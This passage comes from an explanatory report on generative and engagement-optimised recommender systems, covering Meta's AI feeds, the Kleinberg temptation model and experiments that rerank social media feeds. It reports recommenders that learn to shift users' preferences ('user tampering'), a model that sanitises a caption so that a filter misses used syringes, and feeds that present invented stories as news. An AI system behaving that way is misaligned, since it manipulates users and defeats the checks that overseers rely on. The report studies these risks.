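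The paper doesn't give the length of the test, the number of users in each group or a margin of error, all of which matter when judging an effect of around 1%. It also gives no measure of how users fared. Revenue can rise because people see advertisements for things they need, or because the advertisements have become better at persuading them to buy things they will return. Counts of complaints, returned goods and advertisements that users hid would help distinguish these explanations.

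Twenty people compared the new videos with those from an older, fixed production process. They preferred the new videos in 52.9% of comparisons and the old ones in 34.4%. The panel included engineers, product managers and advertising clients, so it leaned towards people who make and pay for advertisements. Automatic judges chose the new videos 70.1% of the time. Their scoring guide gives points for an opening that uses suspense or a "pain-point" and for urgency in the call to action, but none for whether the claims about the product are true.

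### Feeds of AI-made content

Consumer apps that advertise AI content often do something simpler. Meta's Vibes feed, which opened in September 2025, shows only AI-generated clips, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*. Meta later tested Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico, and reported that people were generating three times as much content in the Meta AI app as a year earlier. As Social Media Today points out, people had no simple way to make such videos there before Vibes, so the comparison exaggerates the feed's success.

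The recommender in Meta's Vibes selects from finished AI videos that users asked for, and does not generate any itself. Users can scroll through other people's clips or make their own, as Engadget's *Meta now has a feed for AI slop* explains. OpenAI's Sora app, which the company discontinued in April 2026, was also a feed of AI videos made by users rather than by the recommender.

The main Facebook feed also carries a lot of AI-made posts. Cheap video generators have changed the pool of posts available to the ranking model, but Meta still ranks them by the usual rules. In *Facebook AI Slop Has Grown So Dark*, Tangermann quotes Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president, as saying that the algorithm shows people more of this material if they seem interested and less if they signal that they are not.

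"For You", a section of the Meta AI app that Meta tested in 2026, came much closer to generating content for the individual. Users saw cards with a catchy headline, an image and a few lines of text. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *A Meta saját AI-kattintásvadász hírekkel kísérletezett* that AI produced the topics, pictures and text, and that the app generated the full article when the user tapped the headline.

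Infobae's *Meta prueba un 'feed' de artículos 'clickbait' generados por IA* (2026) summarises The Verge's examination of Meta's feed of AI-generated articles. The articles added little to their headlines and named no sources. In one, a royal butler settled the debate over whether to pour milk before tea, but The Verge's reporter traced the butler to a 2018 BBC comedy. Another, about an experiment with a fake Rolex, appeared to be invented. Some images of members of the British royal family lacked the AI label that Meta's policies require.

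Meta first told The Verge that the daily feed offered tips and content to suit a user's interests "even before you have to ask". It later replaced that statement with one saying the feed was a test for a limited number of users, which it would remove and did not plan to continue. The press reports show that a large company was willing to present invented stories to the public in the format of news, but they don't give evidence of how this small, brief test affected readers.

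These products differ in who asks for the content and who else may see it.

| | What AI makes | What prompts it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's generative interfaces | A page or tool | The user's question | The person who asked |
| Kuaishou's generated advertisements | A video | Predicted interests | Anyone with similar predicted interests |
| Vibes and Sora | A video | Another user's request | Anyone to whom the feed shows it |
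| Meta's "For You" test | Headline, image and article | Presumed interests, then a tap | The person who tapped, perhaps others |

### What can go wrong

*Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates older problems that generation makes worse, such as bias and leaks of private information, from new ones, such as recommendations for things that don't exist. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest, 2026) also sorts possible harms, but concentrates on language models that label, describe or search for items behind the scenes.

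Neither paper documents harm to actual users. Deldjoo and colleagues argue from invented cases and earlier research. Herlihy and colleagues combine earlier research with examples they got by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o. Those examples show that the model can misbehave, but not how often it does in a live product. The reporting on Google's headlines and Meta's "For You" test is better evidence of failures that reached users.

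The butler story came with no source or author, so a reader could not follow a link to the BBC comedy or look up the writer's earlier work. The lack of an author also weakens some of the controls platforms use. X's limit on repeated posts by one author and Kuaishou's curb on content farms both depend on knowing which account a post came from, so they don't help when the platform's own software has written everything.

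Invented facts are harder to catch in prose than in semantic IDs, because software can discard an ID that matches no item. Deldjoo and colleagues imagine a travel assistant that recommends the "PalmSky Beach Resort", which doesn't exist. The sentence looks like any other, so the software has to pick out the name and check it against a list of real hotels. The same problem actually occurred in the fake Rolex experiment, where checking would have been even harder because there is no list of experiences people have really had.

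A system can also pick a good item and describe it badly. In another of Deldjoo and colleagues' invented cases, a traveller asks for a green European city with good public transport for under $500. The assistant suggests Berlin at $450, which fits, but adds that it has none of the chaos of "some third-world cities". This answer would get full marks on a test that scores only the choice of city. Evaluators need to check the choice and the description together, but there's no single correct text to compare against because many descriptions would be acceptable.

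When Herlihy and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it filled gaps in requests with assumptions about people. Asked for travel advice, it reminded a user named Ali to make sure his passport was valid for six months, but told a user named Michael only to organise his documents. Asked to recommend fashion for a 25-year-old stock trader, it chose men's clothes. Telling the model to leave out personal characteristics doesn't fully solve the problem. With that instruction, it responded to a search for outfits for women over 50 with suggestions such as timeless wardrobe staples, which ignored what the user had asked for.

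Generated content may also reach only one person. If a popular post contains a dangerous error, some viewers may report or correct it, and a researcher can look at it later. But if Google's model builds a loan calculator with a mistake in the interest formula, the only person who sees it is the borrower, who asked for it because they can't easily do the sum themselves. This harm is still hypothetical, though Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge occasional inaccuracies in the pages. The risk is lower for Kuaishou's stored advertisements, since many people can see the same video.

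If other users can't catch a mistake, the company has to catch it before the user sees it. Kuaishou has time for this because it makes its videos in advance. Google's pages are harder to check because every check adds to an already long wait, and if the page appears while the model is still writing it, the user can start reading before anyone can check the whole page. When the app generates a story on a tap, the company has very little time to check it.

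Automatic checks are fast, but Deldjoo and colleagues warn that a language model may rate text from its own family of models too highly. Kuaishou's evaluation reduced this risk by using three judges from different companies, but one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also produced the scripts that the Instruction Model learned to write from. Companies also keep retraining these systems, so a model that passed its checks last month may behave differently after an update.

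A check can also fail because the generator leaves out what the check is looking for, which Herlihy and colleagues call sanitisation. They gave GPT-4o a photograph of used syringes and asked for a caption in a positive, uplifting tone where possible. The caption didn't mention the syringes and invited people to join a movement "for a cleaner, healthier planet". When not asked to be positive, GPT-4o described the scene accurately. A filter that reads only the positive caption would let the photograph through, so it needs to check the photograph too.

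## Why can maximising engagement work against the user?

A recommender can work exactly as its engineers intended and still leave people worse off, because what raises engagement does not always benefit the user. The usual explanation is that advertisers pay companies for users' attention. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that advertising is not the only cause. They imagine a platform run solely for its users' happiness, and show that it can still serve them badly if it infers what they want from what they do.

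### Impulse and considered preference

Their example is a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties it without much thought, and the host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills it. But the guest may have been hoping the host would move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

The model gives each user an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a thoughtful side, which looks ahead and whose preferences count as the person's real ones. The user goes through a feed item by item, and for each item gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time. As long as the user's considered interest lasts, each item also brings an average value of *v*. That interest survives each item with probability *q*. Once it has gone, further items bring no value and the user would like to leave. But each item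 also has a probability *p* of triggering an urge to see one more, and the thoughtful side can't leave until an item doesn't trigger that urge. Kleinberg and colleagues call *q* span and *p* moreishness.

An average session therefore contains 1/(1 − *q*) items that the user wanted and *p*/(1 − *p*) that they didn't, which gives

$$\text{benefit}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \text{session length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

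The table works this out for four invented feeds, with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| | Span *q* | Moreishness *p* | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.5 | 0 | 2 items | 4 |
| More interesting feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 10 |
| More tempting feed | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 items | 1 |
| Most tempting feed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 items | 0 |

The more interesting feed and the more tempting one both raise the average session from two items to five, but the user's benefit is 10 with the first and 1 with the second. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish between them. Engagement rises steadily with *p* until *p* exceeds 0.8, when the user foresees a loss and stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues see the same pattern in heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

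Temptation isn't always bad for the user in this model. Gripping content is often more enjoyable, and if value rises with moreishness, the user may gain at first and lose only when the feed becomes even more tempting. Engagement can also be a poor guide to benefit without any temptation, when content holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

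### More to choose from

Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to screens that offer several items at once. Adding items makes it more likely that one of them is good, but also that one appeals to the user's impulses. If each item has a 10% chance of doing the latter, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five items and 88% with twenty. A platform that chooses the number of items to maximise engagement will therefore tend to show more than is best for the user. This doesn't always happen, because a user who fears getting drawn in may become pickier.

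The platform also has to pick what goes on the screen from a much larger set, and a simple calculation shows how the size of that set matters. Suppose that an item's engagement is the sum of its value and its temptation, and that these are independent quantities, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The platform shows the item with the highest sum. Let *m* be the average size of the largest of *n* standard normal draws, which is about 2.51 for a hundred draws and 4.86 for a million. The sum of value and temptation has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning item's engagement averages √2 × *m*. By symmetry, half of that is value:

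$$E[\text{value of the most engaging item}]=\frac{m}{\sqrt2}$$

The value of what the user sees is about 1.77 with a catalogue of a hundred items and 3.44 with a million. The larger catalogue nearly doubles that value and raises temptation by the same amount. A platform that could choose on value alone would provide more value, at 2.51 and 4.86 respectively.

If a unit of temptation harms the user half as much as a unit of value benefits them, the user's net benefit rises from 0.89 to 1.72 as the catalogue grows. If it harms them one and a half times as much, their net loss grows from 0.89 to 1.72 instead.

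The user also does worse if temptation has a heavier tail than value, meaning that extreme temptation is more common than extreme value. If temptation follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve, with the same standard deviation as before, the winning item's value levels off at about 1.4 however large the catalogue gets, while its temptation keeps rising. With even heavier tails, such as those of a power law, the winning item in a huge catalogue is extremely tempting but only average in value.

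Value and temptation may also be negatively correlated, as when a calm, accurate account of a story is duller than the alternatives. If the two vary equally widely, the user still gains, but less. But if temptation varies twice as widely as value and their correlation is −0.8, the value of the most engaging item falls from about −1.1 with a hundred items to −2.2 with a million.

A generator has no fixed *n*, since it can always make another version. It also has more freedom than a platform with a huge catalogue, which can only choose among existing items, each with its own mix of value and temptation. A generator can keep the recipe in a cooking video the same and add faster cuts and a cliffhanger before the oven opens. Kuaishou's advertising system already predicts content and creative style separately. A company could automate the process by repeatedly making small changes to the pace or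 colours of its videos and keeping those that raise engagement in an A/B test. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform selecting from a vast amount of existing content to a party host who can "bioengineer chips with incredible precision", but the comparison fits a generator better.

The same freedom to generate content could also help users, for instance by producing a short repair video that no catalogue contains. Whether it helps or harms them depends on whether it is easier to add value or temptation, and an engagement score doesn't measure the two separately.

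### Changing what people want

So far the user's tastes have stayed fixed. In reality, what people see can change what they like, and a system that benefits from such a change may learn to cause it. Whether it does depends largely on how far ahead its objective looks. In the notation of reinforcement learning, a system that optimises one step picks the action *a* with the highest immediate reward *r*, given the user's current state *s*. A system that optimises a sequence maximises a total over time:

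$$\text{one step: }\max_{a}\;E[r(s_t,a)]\qquad\text{sequence: }\max\;E\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\Big]$$

The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The state includes the user's tastes. Each action affects the next state, but only the sequence objective accounts for this effect.

Suppose someone finishes 50% of the cooking videos they see and 40% of the political outrage videos. A one-step system shows them a cooking video every day, for an expected total of five finished videos in ten days. Suppose also that seeing one outrage video would raise their completion rate for these videos to 80%. A system that maximises the ten-day total would then show outrage every day, because the expected total is 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6 finished videos, even though the first day is slightly worse. If the person stays indefinitely, showing outrage gives the higher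 discounted total whenever the discount factor *γ* is above 0.25.

The one-step system may also change the user's tastes. If it shows cooking videos every day, it may turn a mild interest into a hobby, and it will then recommend videos that suit the hobby. But it doesn't choose each day's video in order to change the user's tastes.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) calls the strategy in the outrage example "user tampering" and tests whether an ordinary algorithm would find it. In a simulated media service, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, learned to make recommendations that shifted the simulated users' preferences. This shows that the algorithm can find the strategy when it exists, but not how easily real people's preferences change, because the researchers had to choose how easily the simulated users' preferences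 would change.

One-step training is not a complete safeguard. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by learning more about its users, as the engineers intend, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The paper calls the incentive to change users hidden if the system doesn't act on it, and warns that a change in the training procedure can reveal it. Long A/B tests could plausibly do the same. If a company trains ten one-step systems and keeps the one whose users are most active after three months, it may select the one that happened to change their tastes most, although none was trained to do that.

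A company's use of reinforcement learning doesn't show whether its system optimises for immediate reactions or over a longer period. OneRec uses reinforcement learning, but its reward covers the predicted reactions to one video at a time, not the user's next three months.

A change of taste may also be welcome. Many people are glad that somebody once introduced them to jazz. But a reward based on use doesn't distinguish between tastes people are glad to have and tastes they regret.

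### Narrowing in a simulated loop

A feed can also narrow because each new model trains on users' reactions to what the previous model showed them. Researchers sometimes call the result an information cocoon. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares generative recommenders with older ones in a simulation called RecLoop.

RecLoop replaces people with software agents, each with a profile that a language model wrote from a real Amazon customer's history. In each round, the recommender offers every agent five products, and a language model, Qwen3-8B, picks one for the agent. The recommender then retrains on the new choices. The simulation ran for 15 rounds, with about 4,900 agents choosing office products and 19,400 choosing toys and games.

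Of the four recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec score items, while TIGER and a small version of OneRec generate semantic IDs. One measure was the overlap between two users' lists, which is the number of products on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of five products have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two. Another measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every product appears equally often and close to 1 if a few products take nearly all the places.

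| | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini coefficient, toys, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The office results support this, and the variety of categories each user saw also tended to decline less under the generative systems. The toy results are less clear, because OneRec ended with the highest overlap of the four systems and both generative systems concentrated on a few popular toys from the start.

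Semantic IDs also let the researchers see where variety disappeared. In TIGER's office recommendations, the variety of first codes, measured by entropy, fell by 53.6%, and that of third codes by only 13.4%. The ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 86.6% in the last. So the system still offered different products, but from fewer broad groups. Larger models kept more variety. In the toy simulation, the largest version of OneRec used 233 of the 256 possible third codes at the end, compared with 70 for the smallest.

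Codes based on shopping behaviour instead of product descriptions made TIGER's narrowing worse on office products, possibly because popular items ended up with similar codes. This may matter for Kuaishou, whose codes draw partly on which videos the same people like. But the effect wasn't consistent, and it partly reversed for OneRec on toys.

These results can't tell us how much real feeds narrow. Yang and colleagues didn't calibrate the agents against actual behaviour, and they ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. Every agent had to pick one of the five products, whereas a bored person can close the app or search for something else. The same language model also made every choice, which may have made the agents more alike than real customers are. RecLoop is more useful for comparing systems under identical conditions, but its version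 of OneRec only learned to predict the next choice. It lacked the reinforcement learning that Kuaishou uses to raise engagement, which is the part of the system that matters most here.

### How creators respond

On most platforms the catalogue also changes, because creators learn what the ranking rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much to use gaming tricks such as clickbait, which take less effort. Both raise engagement, but the tricks make the content worse for users. The platform shows the most engaging item that the user would still accept, since users reject anything that is worse for them than nothing.

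In a simple case, tricks cost creators nothing, every user has the same tastes, and

$$\text{engagement}=\text{quality}+\text{tricks},\qquad \text{benefit}=1+\text{quality}-\text{tricks}$$

A creator who makes no effort on quality can use one unit of tricks before the user's benefit reaches zero, for an engagement of 1. A rival who adds half a unit of quality can use one and a half units of tricks, for an engagement of 2. The rival wins the recommendation, and the user's benefit is still zero. Creators in this game improve quality because it lets them add more tricks before people leave, so the highest-quality items also have the most tricks. If the platform recommended items at random, no creator would use tricks or work on quality, and the user's benefit would be 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are all alike and effortless content has some value for them, engagement ranking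 always leaves them worse off than random recommendation. When users differ in how well they tolerate tricks, engagement ranking can leave them better off.

Making tricks harder can lower the average quality that users see, because creators spend more of their effort on tricks. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing the ranking formula, as X does, might raise quality by making the formula easier to game. But quality is only one part of the benefit to users, and in the simple case, higher quality leaves them no better off. When users vary, a platform can get more engagement by ranking on quality than by ranking on engagement, because the ranking changes what creators make.

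Immorlica and colleagues also looked for the link between quality and tricks in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. They used a post's likes as a proxy for quality and its author's apparent anger as a proxy for tricks. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak evidence of a link, particularly because likes are themselves a form of engagement and angry posts may attract more of them.

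Language models have made some ways of influencing a recommender's rankings very easy. In *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite Amazon product descriptions without changing their meaning. Recommenders that used the descriptions often ranked the rewritten copies above the originals. This preference grew when the researchers trained the recommenders on simulated clicks that included the copies. A seller could therefore gain traffic by rewriting a description, without improving the product.

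The game in *Clickbait vs. Quality* doesn't include a platform that makes its own content, but it suggests what would change. The platform already knows its own formula and has records of what works on whom, so tricks become easier to use. There is also no outside creator who might refuse to use them out of pride or concern for a reputation. But the platform has a reason to hold back, provided that it measures the damage misleading content does to trust and that users have somewhere else to go. It bears all of that damage because it owns the whole feed, whereas a creator who misleads people shares it with everyone else who posts. If the platform maximises engagement up to the point where people leave, the user's benefit is zero again.

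### Do choices show what people want?

A common reply is that nobody has to open these apps. Adults choose how to spend an evening, and outsiders who call the choice a mistake may just dislike other people's tastes. A company that optimises for retention also has good reason to keep users satisfied, because people who regretted using its feed would leave for a rival.

This is partly right even in the model of impulse and considered preference, where longer sessions do mean happier users if there is no temptation and content is of roughly equal value. Retention also provides information that session length doesn't. Suppose people's alternatives to the original feed and the more tempting one in the earlier table instead vary evenly in value from 0 to 3 per item. Everyone uses the original feed, for two items each, but only the 40% whose alternatives are worth less than 1.2 use the more tempting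 one, for five items each. Total use is the same for both feeds, at two items per person across the whole population, while the average session is more than twice as long on the more tempting one. The problem is visible only in the drop in the number of users, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues recommend watching that number.

But a user's return shows only that the feed seems better than the alternative. In the model, someone whose benefit is 1 comes back just as someone whose benefit is 10 does, so retention can rule out the worst feeds without identifying the best. Retention is also a useful measure only if people foresee how a visit will go, which the model assumes they do. A person who opens the app every night expecting to stay five minutes, but stays an hour, will keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off. Shared links and embedded videos can also start a session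 before the thoughtful side has decided anything. A shift in tastes can raise retention without making anyone better off.

So the reply holds for people who know their own habits and have good alternatives, but is weaker for everyone else. Experiments are needed to find out how many people fall into each group. Kleinberg and colleagues cite some in which people who stayed off social media seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier.

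In an early essay calling for action, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommenders optimise for what is easy to measure, which correlates only weakly with what users care about, and that better objectives would also help researchers align more powerful AI. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or about 100 million years every year. If better recommenders would improve that time by 1%, the annual loss from not having them would equal a million years of healthy life. The hours come from company figures, but the estimate of harm is weak because the 1% is an assumption. Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the essay's numbers meant anything.

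The essay also blamed recommenders for addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalisation. A note added in October 2021, after a reader had made the same point, said that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative". Vendrov said he had come to this view over the previous year. He still favoured some changes, such as optimising for what users think of their choices on reflection and letting researchers study the systems from the inside, because he expected them to help even if recommenders weren't causing any particular problem. He also thought that most companies would adopt a well-tested measure of value to users, even if it somewhat reduced short-term growth, and that the main obstacle was that nobody had yet given them one.

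## What have experiments on social media feeds found?

Kleinberg and colleagues' potato-chip model shows that what engages users may not benefit them, but only experiments can measure the size of this gap in real feeds. Researchers have changed the order of posts in people's feeds and paid people to leave a platform or use it less. These experiments answer different questions. Leaving Facebook might make someone happier even if switching to a chronological feed would not, and a ranking that removes insults could still keep users up late.

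Most of the studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to the 69th percentile. An effect of 0.1 SD moves them to the 54th, and 0.03 SD to the 51st. Several studies measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards supporters of their own party than towards supporters of the other one. Researchers usually ask people to rate both feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100.

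### What Twitter's ranking picked out

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one. Over two weeks in February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 American users' ranked feeds, and the team retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The chronological tweets reflect a person's choice of whom to follow, so the comparison shows what the ranking adds to that choice.

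| What users reported | Engagement ranking against chronological order, in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
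| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

All these differences are statistically significant. Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, so engagement was a weak guide to what they wanted. It was a misleading guide for political tweets, because the ranking chose angrier ones and users said they preferred the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site.

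The researchers also constructed a hypothetical third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of about twenty in the survey. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. But it did this mostly by dropping tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed was much less hostile and did not show people more tweets from their own side.

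Nobody used this third feed, and the engagement ranking had already picked half the tweets in its pool. A platform choosing from billions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The survey recorded reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether anyone felt differently about their opponents a week later.

### Switching the algorithm off

To look for lasting changes, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to randomly move some users to a reverse-chronological feed for three months, from late September to late December. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that the chronological feed substantially decreased the time people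 spent on both platforms. Users who were moved to it saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes didn't change significantly.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes two further Facebook experiments from the same project. One removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, and the other cut content from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third. Neither measurably changed polarisation, although people whose feeds had no reshares seemed to know less about the news.

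None of the three experiments found a significant effect on affective polarisation. Each estimated effect was below 0.03 SD, with a margin of error of roughly 0.03 either way. This rules out a large change from a few months of a different feed, but not a small change, one that builds up over years, or one that appears only when everybody's feed changes and politicians and journalists start to write differently. On the other hand, American polarisation was rising for decades before social media existed, which is a good reason to doubt that feeds are its main cause.

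The comparison feed may also have been unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to suppress false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during an overlapping period. Much of the algorithm's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary safeguards. That possibility seriously weakens the finding about untrustworthy content. Its implications for the null results on attitudes are less clear, though the safeguards would have left less room for a chronological feed to improve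 on the algorithmic one.

Meta's involvement also raised doubts about the studies' independence. CSMaP, the New York University centre whose co-director helped lead the project, states in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that Meta could reject study designs only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor findings. Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed to monitor the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but, as Iyer reports, also said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

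### Switching it on

Removing an algorithm that someone has used for years is a different treatment from introducing one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them and off for some of the others.

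The table shows effects in SD, with 95% confidence intervals for the results of switching on.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that the Trump investigations were unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
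| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm off had no effects that were significant at the 5% level. Among people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists, and it favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. People who were new to it began to follow more conservative activists, so even a chronological feed would then have contained more of those activists' posts. Somebody who has used the algorithm for years already follows such accounts, so switching it off leaves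 much of its influence in place.

This would explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect when they switched Meta's algorithms off, but it is still a hypothesis. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may react differently to political posts. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. The result for switching the algorithm on also comes from only about 1,200 people, and the effect seems to have been confined to Republicans and independents. It concerns X in 2023, under one owner. An algorithm that favoured liberal activists might have shifted the political views of a different group in a different direction, and one that favoured non-political content such as football might have had no effect on them.

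The experiment is still the best evidence here that a ranking can change what people think as well as what they see. The algorithm's effect on engagement was about as large as its effect on opinions, and it had no detectable effect on well-being.

### Moving particular posts

Switching between algorithmic and chronological order changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed had less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content. Other researchers have therefore changed the ranking of only one kind of post.

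In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran an experiment on X, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) and published in *Science* the following year. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

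The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with feeds left unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants. In the other, with 529, it added some hostile posts. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the two separate experiments found effects of similar size in opposite directions, which is more convincing than either result alone.

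Participants also answered short surveys inside the feed. On a 100-point scale, they reported about five points less anger when they saw fewer hostile posts and about five points more when they saw more of them. These differences did not appear in the survey the day after the experiment, and nobody checked whether the change in warmth lasted beyond that day. Three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect from the extension, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

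Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes platforms might adopt such a ranking, but it is weak evidence that the ranking would not reduce engagement. Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in stay time as meaningful, and an experiment with 1,256 people is too small to detect a change of that size.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on more platforms. Between September 2024 and February 2025, their extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Participants got either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

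- posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning moved up;
- the same, with insults and moral outrage moved down;
- political posts replaced with ones that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- political posts replaced with ones that a language model expected both sides to value;
- news added from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer. People felt a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. The result is significant at the 5% level but not secure, because the team had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankings had any effect, ten independent tests at that level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The result is supported by the estimates for the five rankings,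 which are all in the same direction. Two were significant separately: the version that moved outrage down (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD).

An effect of 0.027 would fall well within the margins of error of the 2020 Facebook experiments. The studies that "found nothing" and the one that "reduced polarisation" may have measured the same small effect, and the headlines differ mainly because only the latter's result was statistically significant. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees to two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. That is correct, since the rise averages 0.6 degrees a year, but the comparison makes the effect look large partly because the rise is slow.

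Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD), mainly in the groups shown added news or stereotype-defying posts. There was no detectable effect on well-being, and even the people shown extra news did not know more about the news. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X is surprising if X's ranking already maximises time, and it suggests that a company can't assume every kinder ranking will lose it users. But these changes are only 12 to 22 seconds a day and were measured only on desktop computers, whereas most people use social media on their phones.

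Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people would pass on calmer posts and creators would adapt. That is plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test it. Creators could also adapt in unwelcome ways, as they do in the game in *Clickbait vs. Quality*.

### Leaving the platform

Deactivation experiments measure the effect of leaving a platform altogether. They don't isolate the effect of its ranking, because someone who leaves Facebook also loses its birthday reminders and local groups, and no longer spends an hour a day on it.

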